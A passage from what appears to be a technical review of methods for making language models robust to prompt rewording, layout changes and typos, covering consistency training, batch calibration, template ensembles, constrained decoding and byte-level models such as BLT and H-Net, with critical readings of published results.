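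The simplest alternative was to train on all the templates without a consistency penalty, which helped the small models a good deal. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 with the worst template after training on one template per dataset, and 0.363 after training on many. Qwen3 0.6B's score rose from 0.308 to 0.449. PPCL usually did no better.

PPCL is supposed to reduce divergence, and on the validation data it had the lowest divergence of any method for both Llama models. On the unseen tasks that advantage disappeared, and for Llama 3.2 1B PPCL had the highest divergence of all the methods that used several templates. Training on varied templates had by itself cut the divergence on validation data to between a half and a fifth, leaving little for the penalty to reduce.

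How the examples were grouped into batches, the sets a model learns from at one time, mattered more. Putting every template of an example in the same batch worked poorly. The updates for different templates pulled 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions. Using one template per batch avoided this conflict and gave the most reliable gains.

No template here counts as clean, so the average over templates is the closest measure of clean accuracy. For Qwen3 8B, that average rose from 0.634 with one template per dataset to 0.673 with the best of the varied-template methods. But on Llama 3.1 8B, several of these methods lowered the score on the worst template. PPCL did come first on that model when measured by whether the model ranks the right answer highest. The researchers tuned the weight of the consistency penalty only on the two smallest models, so better tuning might have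 helped PPCL on the others. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

### Changes that were absent from training

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues report better results on unfamiliar prompts in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025). Their method needs no labelled answers. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats, and if more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training target for every format. A second part of the loss pulls the other outputs towards those that gave the majority answer most confidently.

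Across 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.6% on average and the F1 score by 8.9%. Training on only five or ten formats also improved results on unseen formats. When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations.

This result may not contradict the retest, because the two used different baselines. Hejabi and colleagues compared their models mainly with the untrained model, while Sadrieh and Štefánik compared PPCL with a model that had trained on varied templates. Training on varied prompts may well carry over to new ones even if the consistency penalty adds little. Hejabi and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since training on the majority answer alone raised F1 by 8.4%, nearly as much as the full method.

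Neither experiment tested typos. The closest evidence comes from an earlier method called CoIN, which trains a model to represent paraphrases of an instruction similarly and different tasks differently. According to Hejabi and colleagues, CoIN's training used only paraphrases, but its tests also included typos, substituted words and random text. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than after more ordinary instruction tuning. This small gain is averaged over several kinds of change, so it doesn't show how much paraphrase training helps with typos. Sadrieh and Štefánik also retested CoIN, and it had the highest average only on Qwen3 8B.

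### Training a model to check its own paraphrase

For multiple-choice questions, Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used training examples with instructions to restate the question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option is still right. This makes consistency part of the written reply instead of a term in the loss, and so lengthens each answer.

Choi had two commercial models paraphrase each question, then used LoRA to train three small models on 2,194 general-knowledge questions and 4,998 maths questions. The table gives results before and after training. Accuracy covers the original wording and both paraphrases, because Choi does not report it for the original alone. Variation is the average standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question, in percentage points, calculated from Choi's logarithmic score.

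| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | Variation | Maths, accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1%, 79.8% | 22.0, 16.2 | 73.8%, 68.5% | 26.4, 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7%, 73.5% | 15.8, 13.8 | 34.4%, 40.5% | 15.1, 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2%, 82.1% | 13.9, 13.2 | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.5, 3.5 |

Accuracy and consistency each rose in five of the six cases, but not the same five. On maths, Llama became more consistent but its accuracy fell by over 5 points. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which fine-tunes Qwen3 8B on difficult paraphrases, avoids giving credit for consistent but wrong answers by counting a question as right only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly.

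Llama's large gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi kept only questions that this same Llama model had answered inconsistently, getting one or two of the three wordings right in every order of the options and failing on the rest. Almost any retraining would change which questions the model answers inconsistently, so its variation on the selected questions would tend to fall even if it were no more consistent in general. The selection did not depend on Mistral or Qwen, and their variation either fell by at most 2 points or rose.

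The test paraphrases came from the same two commercial models as the training paraphrases, and the tests included no typos or single-word synonyms. Choi's results therefore don't show whether learning to check a paraphrase helps with other kinds of change.

### Training on damaged instructions

For misspellings, the most direct test is *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025). It fine-tuned four base models on 122,806 examples of instructions and replies, with none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructions damaged. The damage was an equal mix of six kinds: misspelling a quarter of the words; replacing, deleting, inserting or shuffling about a quarter; and removing common words such as "the". The text that the instructions applied to stayed the same.

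These are scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, first with clean test instructions and then with all of them damaged:

| Model | Raw | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7%, 54.9% | 66.8%, 50.6% | 67.0%, 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5%, 55.0% | 63.0%, 56.5% | 62.7%, 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.7%, 68.1% | 83.8%, 70.8% | 83.3%, 70.6% |
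| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.3%, 68.1% | 81.8%, 70.1% | 81.2%, 70.6% |

Fine-tuning with half the instructions damaged changed accuracy on clean instructions by at most 0.6 points compared with fine-tuning on clean instructions alone. It raised accuracy on damaged instructions by 4.2 points for the smaller Qwen model and made almost no difference for the other three. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest gain on damaged instructions was only 1.4 points, for Llama 3.1 70B trained with every instruction damaged.

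Another experiment suggests why. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with their words in completely random order, and it did about as well on clean tests as a model tuned on intact instructions. The model could probably work out most tasks from the text that followed the instruction, so it had little need to learn to read damaged instructions. But when a user's question contains a typo, the model may have no other text to work from.

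Some of the damage also removed words the task depended on. Deleting two words from "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" left "Which has the correct adjective", and the model answered wrongly. Training could not teach the model to reliably recover the missing words. The experiment tested only the six kinds of damage used in training, so it doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar kinds.

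The scores on damaged maths problems from GSM8K look faulty. Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on clean instructions, scored 80.6% on clean prompts, 12.6% when a quarter of the prompts were damaged, and 44.6% when all were. The scores on damaged sets rise almost in proportion to the share of damaged prompts, as if the program had counted correct answers only among those prompts but divided by the total number of prompts.

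### Does ordinary instruction tuning make models more brittle?

The evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning, which most models in use have had, makes models more robust. In PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B was generally more robust to altered prompts than the base version. But Zhao and colleagues concluded from their MulTypo experiments that instruction tuning may make models more brittle.

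Part of the disagreement is about what "brittle" means. Zhao and colleagues compared losses in percentage points, and a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. Suppose a raw model falls from 30% to 24% and its tuned version from 48% to 40%. The tuned version loses more points (8 against 6) but a smaller share of its score (17% against 20%), and still gives far more right answers. Zhao and colleagues published relative losses only for the tuned models, so readers can't tell from their averages how often this happened.

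The two groups also changed different parts of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used film reviews and grammar judgements, and searched for changes to the instruction that made models perform worse. Instruction tuning could plausibly help against such changes because it trains a model on many phrasings of instructions. Zhao and colleagues put random typos in the question or passage and left the instruction alone. They also gave every model three worked examples, which would have reduced the raw models' usual disadvantage by showing what form the answer should take.

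The table from Alajrami and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it lists each tuned model beside the untuned model it started from, with both scored on the same test. Tuning on clean instructions had no consistent effect on robustness. The smaller Qwen model became more brittle by any measure, since its score on damaged instructions fell by 4.3 points while its clean score stayed the same. The larger Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B became more robust by any measure.

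Whether tuning made Llama 3.1 70B more robust depends on the measure. Tuning raised its accuracy on damaged instructions by 2 points, but the drop in accuracy caused by the damage grew from 10.2 points to 11.7, and its PDR rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The tuned model would count as more brittle by Zhao and colleagues' measure, although it gave more right answers on both damaged and undamaged instructions.

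The effect of tuning also depends on the task. On MMLU, the losses of the raw and tuned versions differed by 0.6 points or less for all four models. Higher clean scores, different tasks and different measures can therefore explain much of the conflict, but not the result for the smaller Qwen model. The tuning in this experiment was also much lighter than what companies give their chat models, so it can't settle the question for those models.

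### Noise in pre-training data

Zhu and colleagues did not test their proposal to include low-quality text in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. A proper test would require training two models from scratch on the same text, with errors added for only one of them, which is very expensive for models of current size. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier group proposed pre-training on noisy text with a loss similar to CoIN's, but for smaller multilingual models that represent text instead of generating it.

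The evidence for large language models is indirect. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models cope better with realistic typos because their training text contains them. If so, real typos from a site that is common in training data should be among the easiest to handle.

Zhao and colleagues inserted real errors from Wikipedia's edit history into questions for Gemma 3 4B, on five tasks and at three error rates. The model scored higher with the Wikipedia errors than with random typos in only 8 of 15 comparisons. It scored higher with MulTypo's artificial keyboard errors than with the Wikipedia errors in 13 of 15. On maths problems with errors in 70% of the words, the model scored 16.4 with Wikipedia errors, much closer to its score with random typos than to its score with MulTypo's.

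These results don't fit the explanation well, but they don't refute it. The Wikipedia collection includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which can make a maths problem unsolvable however many typos the model was trained on. The errors were also taken out of their original context and inserted into the questions, so the training data probably never contained them in those sentences.

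## Five methods against prompt-format changes, compared on 52 tasks

A model's answer can change when only the layout of the prompt changes. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but they mostly tested each one on its own set of models, tasks and layouts. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them under the same conditions.

The researchers used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 52 tasks had two to four possible answers each and included logic problems, reading comprehension and detecting racial stereotypes. The researchers built each layout by choosing settings for up to six features, such as the capitalisation of "Question", the punctuation after it, and the style of the option labels. One layout might read "Question: … A) … B) … Answer:", and another "QUESTION- … 1.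 … 2. … ANSWER-", with each part on a new line.

The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples in the same layout as the question. For each task, the researchers measured the spread in accuracy across ten layouts. A method counted as beating the baseline on a model if its average spread over the 52 tasks was significantly lower.

### Batch calibration

Some layouts make a model lean towards one answer whatever the question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed estimating this lean from a batch of unlabelled items and subtracting it. In the version that Seleznyov and colleagues tested, the corrected score of an answer y for an item x is

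ln P(y | x) − the average of ln P(y | x′) over all items x′ in the batch

and the system picks the answer with the highest corrected score. Suppose a layout makes a model lean towards "negative" on four film reviews, with these made-up probabilities:

| Review | Negative, positive | Answer | Corrected scores | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot was dull | 90%, 10% | negative | 0.25, −0.90 | negative |
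| I left halfway through | 80%, 20% | negative | 0.14, −0.20 | negative |
| The cast was superb | 60%, 40% | negative | −0.15, 0.49 | positive |
| I laughed all evening | 55%, 45% | negative | −0.24, 0.61 | positive |

The average logarithm is −0.36 for "negative" and −1.41 for "positive". Subtracting these averages gives the third review a score of ln 0.6 + 0.36 = −0.15 for "negative" and ln 0.4 + 1.41 = 0.49 for "positive". The model had given the two favourable reviews a lower probability of being negative than the other reviews, but its lean towards "negative" had kept this difference from affecting its answers.

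Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small version and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one, though the large version got worse on three tasks. About ten unlabelled items were enough to estimate the model's bias.

An earlier method estimated the lean by replacing the item with "N/A". On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, this cut the small version's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model treated the "N/A" in the answer as a match for the "N/A" in the question.

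Batch calibration also did best at reducing spread in the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues. It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced spread on six. It needs no training and almost no extra computation.

### Template ensembles

A *template ensemble* runs each question in several layouts, averages each answer's probability across them and picks the answer with the highest average. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) found that four or five layouts were usually enough. On film-review sentences, averaging over five layouts raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 83% to 95% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 14 points to 1.

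A developer could instead look for one good layout, but it might not suit another model. Voronov and colleagues ranked 30 layouts for each of 19 models, and only a few pairs of models shared seven or more of their ten best layouts. Adding examples to the prompt could also change which layouts worked best.

When Seleznyov and colleagues used ensembles of five layouts, spread fell significantly on four of the eight models, but accuracy was lower than with the baseline. They traced the loss to single layouts that performed badly and distorted the average. For example, if four layouts give "negative" a probability of 60% and the fifth gives it 1%, the average is 48%, so the ensemble answers "positive".

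The accuracy measure may also have favoured the baseline. It was each method's median accuracy over layouts, and a few bad layouts barely affect the baseline's median, whereas one bad layout can spoil any ensemble that contains it.

### Sensitivity-aware decoding

*Sensitivity-aware decoding* penalises answers whose scores change a lot when the input changes. It picks the answer y with the highest value of

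α × P(y | x) − (1 − α) × s

where s is the variance of the answer's score over several altered copies of the input, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Seleznyov and colleagues set α to 0.7 and made five copies, each with 15% of the tokens replaced at random. If "negative" had a probability of 0.55 and a variance of 0.6, it would score 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.205. "Positive", with a probability of 0.45 and a variance of 0.1, would score 0.285 and win.

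The method was already unreliable in the paper that introduced it, *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023). Compared with ordinary decoding, it raised accuracy in 25 of 75 cases and lowered it in 44, even though the paper reports the method's best accuracy in each case. It helped most with prompts that gave the model little guidance. Random tokens may also replace the word that a question depends on, making even a correct answer look unstable.

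### Fine-tuning on varied layouts

The other two methods change the model. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each model on up to 1,000 examples per task, with copies of the examples in different layouts. This raised accuracy far above the baseline, as expected from training on the same 52 tasks. But it reduced spread significantly on only one model, increased it on another and made no significant difference on the other six.

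The accuracy gain depended on the training tasks. When the researchers trained the models on about 50,000 short-answer examples from another collection, accuracy fell below the baseline. New combinations of familiar layout features made little difference.

Adding the consistency loss from Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning made things worse. Accuracy was lower and spread higher than with plain fine-tuning on every model. (The published version of the paper, by Seleznyov and colleagues, counts four methods instead of five, apparently leaving this one out.)

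Varying the layouts may still have helped. The researchers did not fine-tune any model on a single layout for comparison, and doing so might have increased spread, an increase that the varied layouts would have prevented. Sadrieh and Štefánik did make that comparison, using reworded and restructured prompts instead of small layout changes, and found that variety improved small models' performance on their worst prompt.

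Spread can also miss changes in individual answers. If one layout causes errors on 50 questions and another causes errors on 50 different ones, accuracy is the same and the spread is zero, even though 100 answers have changed between right and wrong. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that such mismatches are common. On average, 54% of the variation in scores on individual examples came from the interaction between example and phrasing, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example.

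Sadrieh's method changes how the training program combines updates from different phrasings. When the updates would move a parameter in opposite directions, the program finds the majority direction and averages only the updates that agree with it. One version first discards the smallest updates, and another discards updates at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. The method nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of overall accuracy, but only in models that Sadrieh fine-tuned in full, without LoRA.

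### When one answer makes up 90% of the items

A weakness of batch calibration is that, with two possible answers, it always assigns at least one item to each, unless the model scores every item identically. If all four film reviews in the example had been negative, the correction would have changed two right answers to wrong ones.

To test this, Seleznyov and colleagues removed items from each task until the most common answer made up 90% of those left. They scored the methods by Matthews correlation, which, unlike accuracy, gives no credit for always choosing the common answer. The table shows average ranks over models and tasks, where 1 is best:

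| Method | Original items | One answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

All the methods did worse on the unbalanced items, but batch calibration declined most and fell behind the baseline. In content moderation, for example, most posts are harmless, and batch calibration could flag far too many of them. Even on the original items, batch calibration ranked only slightly ahead of the baseline, so its higher average accuracy may come from large gains on some tasks.

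With some labelled data, a developer can adjust the strength of the correction. Zhou and colleagues multiplied it by a factor chosen using labelled data, which raised average accuracy on PaLM 2 from 74.3% to 75.3%. They did not test this on deliberately unbalanced data, but a smaller factor should do less harm there. Seleznyov and colleagues recommend on their conference poster basing the correction on how common each answer really is.

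### Choosing among the options instead of writing freely

How the system obtains an answer also affects its sensitivity to layout. In free generation, the model writes a reply, and the grading program checks whether it matches the right answer. In *probability ranking*, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives the permitted answers and picks the highest. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, its standard deviation over layouts in points:

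| Model | Free generation | Probability ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% (14) | 58% (3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% (16) | 66% (1.5) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46% (5.5) | 46% (4.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% (6.5) | 57% (4.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% (5.5) | 63% (3) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49% (6) | 55% (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59% (6) | 61% (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% (7) | 67% (2) |

Ranking was steadier on all eight models and never less accurate, probably because it always produces a permitted answer. A freely written reply may be right but in a form that the grading program rejects.

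In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) found strong evidence for this explanation by measuring how often a program could extract an answer from the reply. Mehta gave four older open models the same questions in five formats, which also asked for different forms of reply. Averaged over seven tasks, the spread across formats was 2.4 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, 22.1 for Mistral 7B, 55.4 for Gemma 2 9B and 76.3 for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

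When the prompt asked for JSON, a structured format that programs can read, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code-block marker, which the prompt had forbidden. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all models, tasks and formats, accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the share of replies with a readable answer. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which probably hurt the format that asked for reasoning before the answer.

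Token Constraint Decoding forces the answer into a permitted form. At each step, it subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token not on a list of allowed answers, such as the letters A to E. It adds up each token's adjusted scores over all steps and picks the token with the highest total. A penalty of 1 effectively bans the tokens not on the list, since no probability is higher than 1.

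*Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* tests its method against a tiny change, an extra space after "Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, the space cut the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 62.1% to 34.3%. The method brought it back to 56.1% when the prompt also listed the permitted answers. For Gemma 3 1B, accuracy fell from 43.0% to zero and returned to just over 40%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so zero suggests that Gemma's replies were in the wrong form, not that it misread every question.

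On the broad exam MMLU, with the extra space in the prompt, Gemma scored zero without the method and 39.0% with it. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.9% with the method and the prompt change, compared with 21.3% on clean prompts without the method. The clean scores are all for undefended models, so they don't show how much the method lowers scores on clean input. The best penalty also differed between models. Llama 3.2 1B scored highest at about 0.4, while Gemma improved sharply only at 1.

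Neither ranking nor a list of allowed tokens works for tasks with open-ended answers. Seleznyov and colleagues compared ways of choosing each token on maths problems that required a written solution. They found that one method could be twice as sensitive to layout as another, but which method was less sensitive depended on the model.

### Voting over layouts with larger models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the 52 tasks. Template ensembles normally need the model's probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide, so the researchers took a majority vote among the answers instead. The table includes two of the small models, without a vote, for comparison:

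| Model | Accuracy, single layout | Spread | Accuracy, vote | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 74.2% | 2.8 |

Even without voting, the larger models' spread was at most about a quarter of the small models', although it still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. The larger models' prompts included an instruction in capital letters to output only the answer, which may have reduced the spread. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them.

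Voting avoided the loss of accuracy that averaging had caused in the small models, probably because a bad layout gets only one vote, however confident the model's answer. Voting may work less well when there are many possible answers, since Voronov and colleagues found in early trials that it did poorly on tasks with many categories.

A vote over five layouts takes five calls per question. Choosing one of the five layouts at random for each question would probably achieve much of the same reduction in spread with one call, because good and bad layouts would average out over the task. The extra calls are worthwhile only if they also make individual answers more accurate or more consistent. Accuracy hardly changed here, and spread does not measure the consistency of individual answers.

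### Layout sensitivity in newer models

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 are now old, but later results also show low sensitivity in many strong models. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had a range of 3.3 points, which is similar to GPT-4.1's spread, although the tasks and layouts were different.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model from Nvidia, compares three such models on prompts that differed in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the question. The figures are standard deviations of accuracy over the prompts, in points:

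| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B Thinking | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| Broad exam (MMLU-Pro) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition maths | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |

All these values are below the 5.5 to 6.5 points that the Llama models showed under free generation. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and Nvidia averaged each prompt's accuracy over eight runs, which removes some random variation. These models are fairly small, so size alone does not explain their stability. Their training to reason before answering may have contributed.

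*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested how well models calculate the state of an electricity network when given four different prompt formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct result in 37% to 38% of cases with every format. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate overall, but its best format on 50 cases did clearly worse than another format on 100 new cases.

Newer models can still depend heavily on prompt format on some tasks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with their company's rule-checking system on legal questions. They attribute the largest gaps mainly to GPT-5.4's sensitivity to prompt format. They sell the rival system, but this explanation is more favourable to GPT-5.4 than blaming its legal reasoning would be.

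They also found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no announced version change. A developer who depends on one layout may therefore need to repeat the test from time to time, even without switching models.

### Typos, synonyms and access to probabilities

These layout results are weak evidence about typos and synonyms because Seleznyov and colleagues left the words unchanged. Batch calibration removes a bias shared by all the items in a batch. A misspelled instruction could cause such a bias, since every item comes with the same instruction. But users make different typos in different questions, and subtracting the batch average cannot restore a mistyped word.

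Changing a prompt's layout does not correct a typo, because the same misspelling appears in every version. Training on varied punctuation does not expose a model to misspelled or unfamiliar words.

Controlling the form of the answer is more likely to carry over. In Schmidtová and colleagues' translation experiment, misspelled instructions often led models to add text around a translation that had changed little. Constraining the reply might prevent such additions, but it would not help a model that had misunderstood the question.

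Some of these methods are also unavailable to customers of commercial models. Batch calibration, averaged ensembles, sensitivity-aware decoding, probability ranking and Token Constraint Decoding all need the model's output probabilities. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, but customers usually have little control over the training method and settings.

Majority voting needs only the text of the answers. Mixture of Formats, which gives each worked example a different layout, needs only a change to the prompt. Some services also let developers require replies in a fixed structure, which the service enforces as the model writes. Mehta recommends this when a program must read the replies, but did not test how much it reduces the spread.

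## Reading bytes or varied token splits instead of fixed tokens

Typos do harm partly by breaking familiar tokens into unfamiliar pieces, so another possible defence is to change how a model divides text. A *byte-level* model has no fixed vocabulary of tokens and reads text one byte at a time (an English letter is one byte, and a Chinese character is three). A less drastic option is to keep the vocabulary but vary how the tokeniser splits words during training. Both options require changing the model itself, so customers of a commercial service can't use them.

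### One typo, divided three ways

*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, uses the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The table shows what a model would receive in each case. The splits in the last row are made up.

| Method | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokeniser | doctor | doc + tro |
| Bytes | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |
| Varied splits | In training: doctor, doc + tor or do + c + tor | doc + tro |

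With the ordinary tokeniser, "doctor" and the typo "doctro" have no token in common. As bytes, they share the first four, and the last two are swapped. With varied splits, the typo is still split into "doc" and "tro", but "doc" was often the first token of "doctor" in training, which may help the model infer the word.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word. In the *TokSuite* comparison, tokenisers that kept whole words as single tokens tended to be more vulnerable to such errors than those that used smaller pieces.

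### How the Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes

*ByT5* (2021), an early byte-level model, was adapted from Google's multilingual mT5 with as few changes as possible. It handled noisy text better than token-based models but had to run all its layers on every byte. An English token averages more than four bytes, so ByT5 needed over four times as many steps for the same text.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced this cost by grouping bytes into *patches*. Their model, BLT, which they developed at Meta, works like this:

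1. A small language model with 100 million parameters estimates the probability of each possible next byte.
2. Where the next byte is hard to predict, a new patch begins. Predictable bytes join the current patch.
3. A small encoder condenses each patch into one list of numbers.
4. The large main model runs once per patch.
5. A small decoder turns the result back into bytes.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the next byte is. It is H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible next bytes and p is the probability of each. If one byte has a probability of 90% and another 10%, H is 0.47. If four bytes are equally likely, H is 2. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" and the first "e" are hard to predict, so "G" forms a one-byte patch and "e" starts another that runs to the end of the name.

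A typo can still disrupt this process. After "doctr", the small model's prediction of the next byte would probably be uncertain, which would start an extra patch. The encoder also looks up stored numbers for every run of three to eight bytes, and only three of the ten runs in "doctor" also appear in "doctro" ("doc", "oct" and "doct"). But the main model's input depends on the individual letters, which an ordinary tokeniser discards.

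### Clean and noisy scores for matched models

Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a token-based Llama 3 model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data (about a trillion tokens) with the same amount of computation. On seven clean benchmarks, BLT averaged 61.1% and Llama 3 averaged 60.0%. BLT did better on four and slightly worse on three.

The comparison was not quite equal when the models answered questions, because the researchers lowered BLT's threshold for starting a new patch. The lower threshold improved BLT's scores but made it take more steps.

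They then added noise to HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most natural of four endings to a passage, so guessing would score 25%. They added it to the passage, the endings or both, and averaged the results. The last column is for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 16 times as much data.

| Noise | Example | Llama 3, matched | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The plot was dull | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
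| Spaced capitals | T H E P L O T | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| 10% of characters dropped | The plt was dull | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Random capitals | tHe PLot wAs DuLl | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| 20% of characters repeated | Thee plott was dulll | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| All capitals | THE PLOT WAS DULL | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Average with noise | | 56.9% | 65.1% | 64.3% |

(The paper prints 64.3% for BLT's average too, but its five scores average 65.1%, which also fits the paper's statement that BLT led the matched model by 8 points.)

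BLT beat the matched Llama model on every kind of noise without losing accuracy on clean text, and its PDR was 0.19 compared with Llama's 0.28. However, much of the gain came from text with unusual capitals and spacing, which are not spelling mistakes. BLT helped least with dropped characters, the noise closest to an ordinary typo, where it lost 22.4 points and Llama lost 25.3.

Repeated characters lowered Llama's score by 22.1 points and BLT's by 14.0. A likely reason for the difference is that repetition keeps all the original letters, while a dropped letter is missing however the model divides the text. The test did not include swapped letters or neighbouring-key errors, so it provides little evidence about two of the most common typing errors.

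### More training data as an alternative

Llama 3.1 reached nearly the same average as BLT while using tokens. It did better than BLT on spaced capitals, about as well on dropped characters and unusual capitals, and 5 points worse on repeated characters. More training therefore seems to give much of the same robustness, though Llama 3.1's data may also have been of a different kind. Nobody has trained BLT on that much data, so it isn't clear whether its advantage would last.

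Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that it is hard for models to learn about characters from more data. Their results on CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters, support this. BLT scored 54.1%, the matched Llama model 27.5% and Llama 3.1 20.0%. But a model can answer a misspelled question without being able to spell, so CUTE is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary tasks with typos.

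### Byte-level models of 2025 and 2026

H-Net, the model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide the text as part of its main training, so it needs no separate model to find the boundaries. The researchers compared it with a token-based model that had the same training data and used the same computation per byte. These are HellaSwag scores for the larger pair, with 1.3 billion parameters for the token-based model and 1.6 billion for H-Net:

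| Noise | Token-based model | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Characters dropped | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Characters repeated | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Spaced capitals | 31.6% | 31.1% |

H-Net led by 16 to 19 points on text with unusual capitals, but by only about 4 on text with dropped or repeated characters, which was no more than its lead on clean text. Both models scored close to chance on the last three kinds of noise, so there was little room for a difference.

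In the same experiments, a byte-level model that did not group bytes was less accurate than a smaller token-based model on clean text and no better on noisy text. With the same amount of computation, the byte-level model averaged 44.1% on seven clean benchmarks and the token-based model averaged 53.3%. Both scored about 31% on noisy HellaSwag.

Two papers from 2026 add little evidence on typos. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* reports scores of 39.7% on text in capitals for its variant of H-Net and 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2 model. In *Going Deeper With Memories*, a small byte-level model averaged 29.0% over clean and noisy HellaSwag, and a standard Transformer averaged 27.7%. Both averages are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much about robustness.

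### Splitting words at random during training

Most tokenisers use *byte-pair encoding*, or BPE, which starts from single characters and merges common pairs into longer tokens. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) skips some of these merges at random during training, so the model sees the same word split in different ways.

The researchers tested this on translation, giving each word of the source text a 10% chance of having a character removed, inserted or replaced. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. In one comparison, BPE-dropout raised the score from 27.4 to 28.0 on clean text and from 24.5 to 26.0 on misspelled text, which reduced the loss from misspelling by about a third. These were dedicated translation models, much smaller than today's language models.

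BPE-dropout is hard to add to an existing model because it can produce pieces that are not in the model's vocabulary. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by tokenising the text as usual and then splitting randomly chosen tokens into pairs of tokens already in the vocabulary. By default, it attempts one split for every ten tokens. A piece can split again, so "example" might become "exam" and "ple", and then "ex", "am" and "ple".

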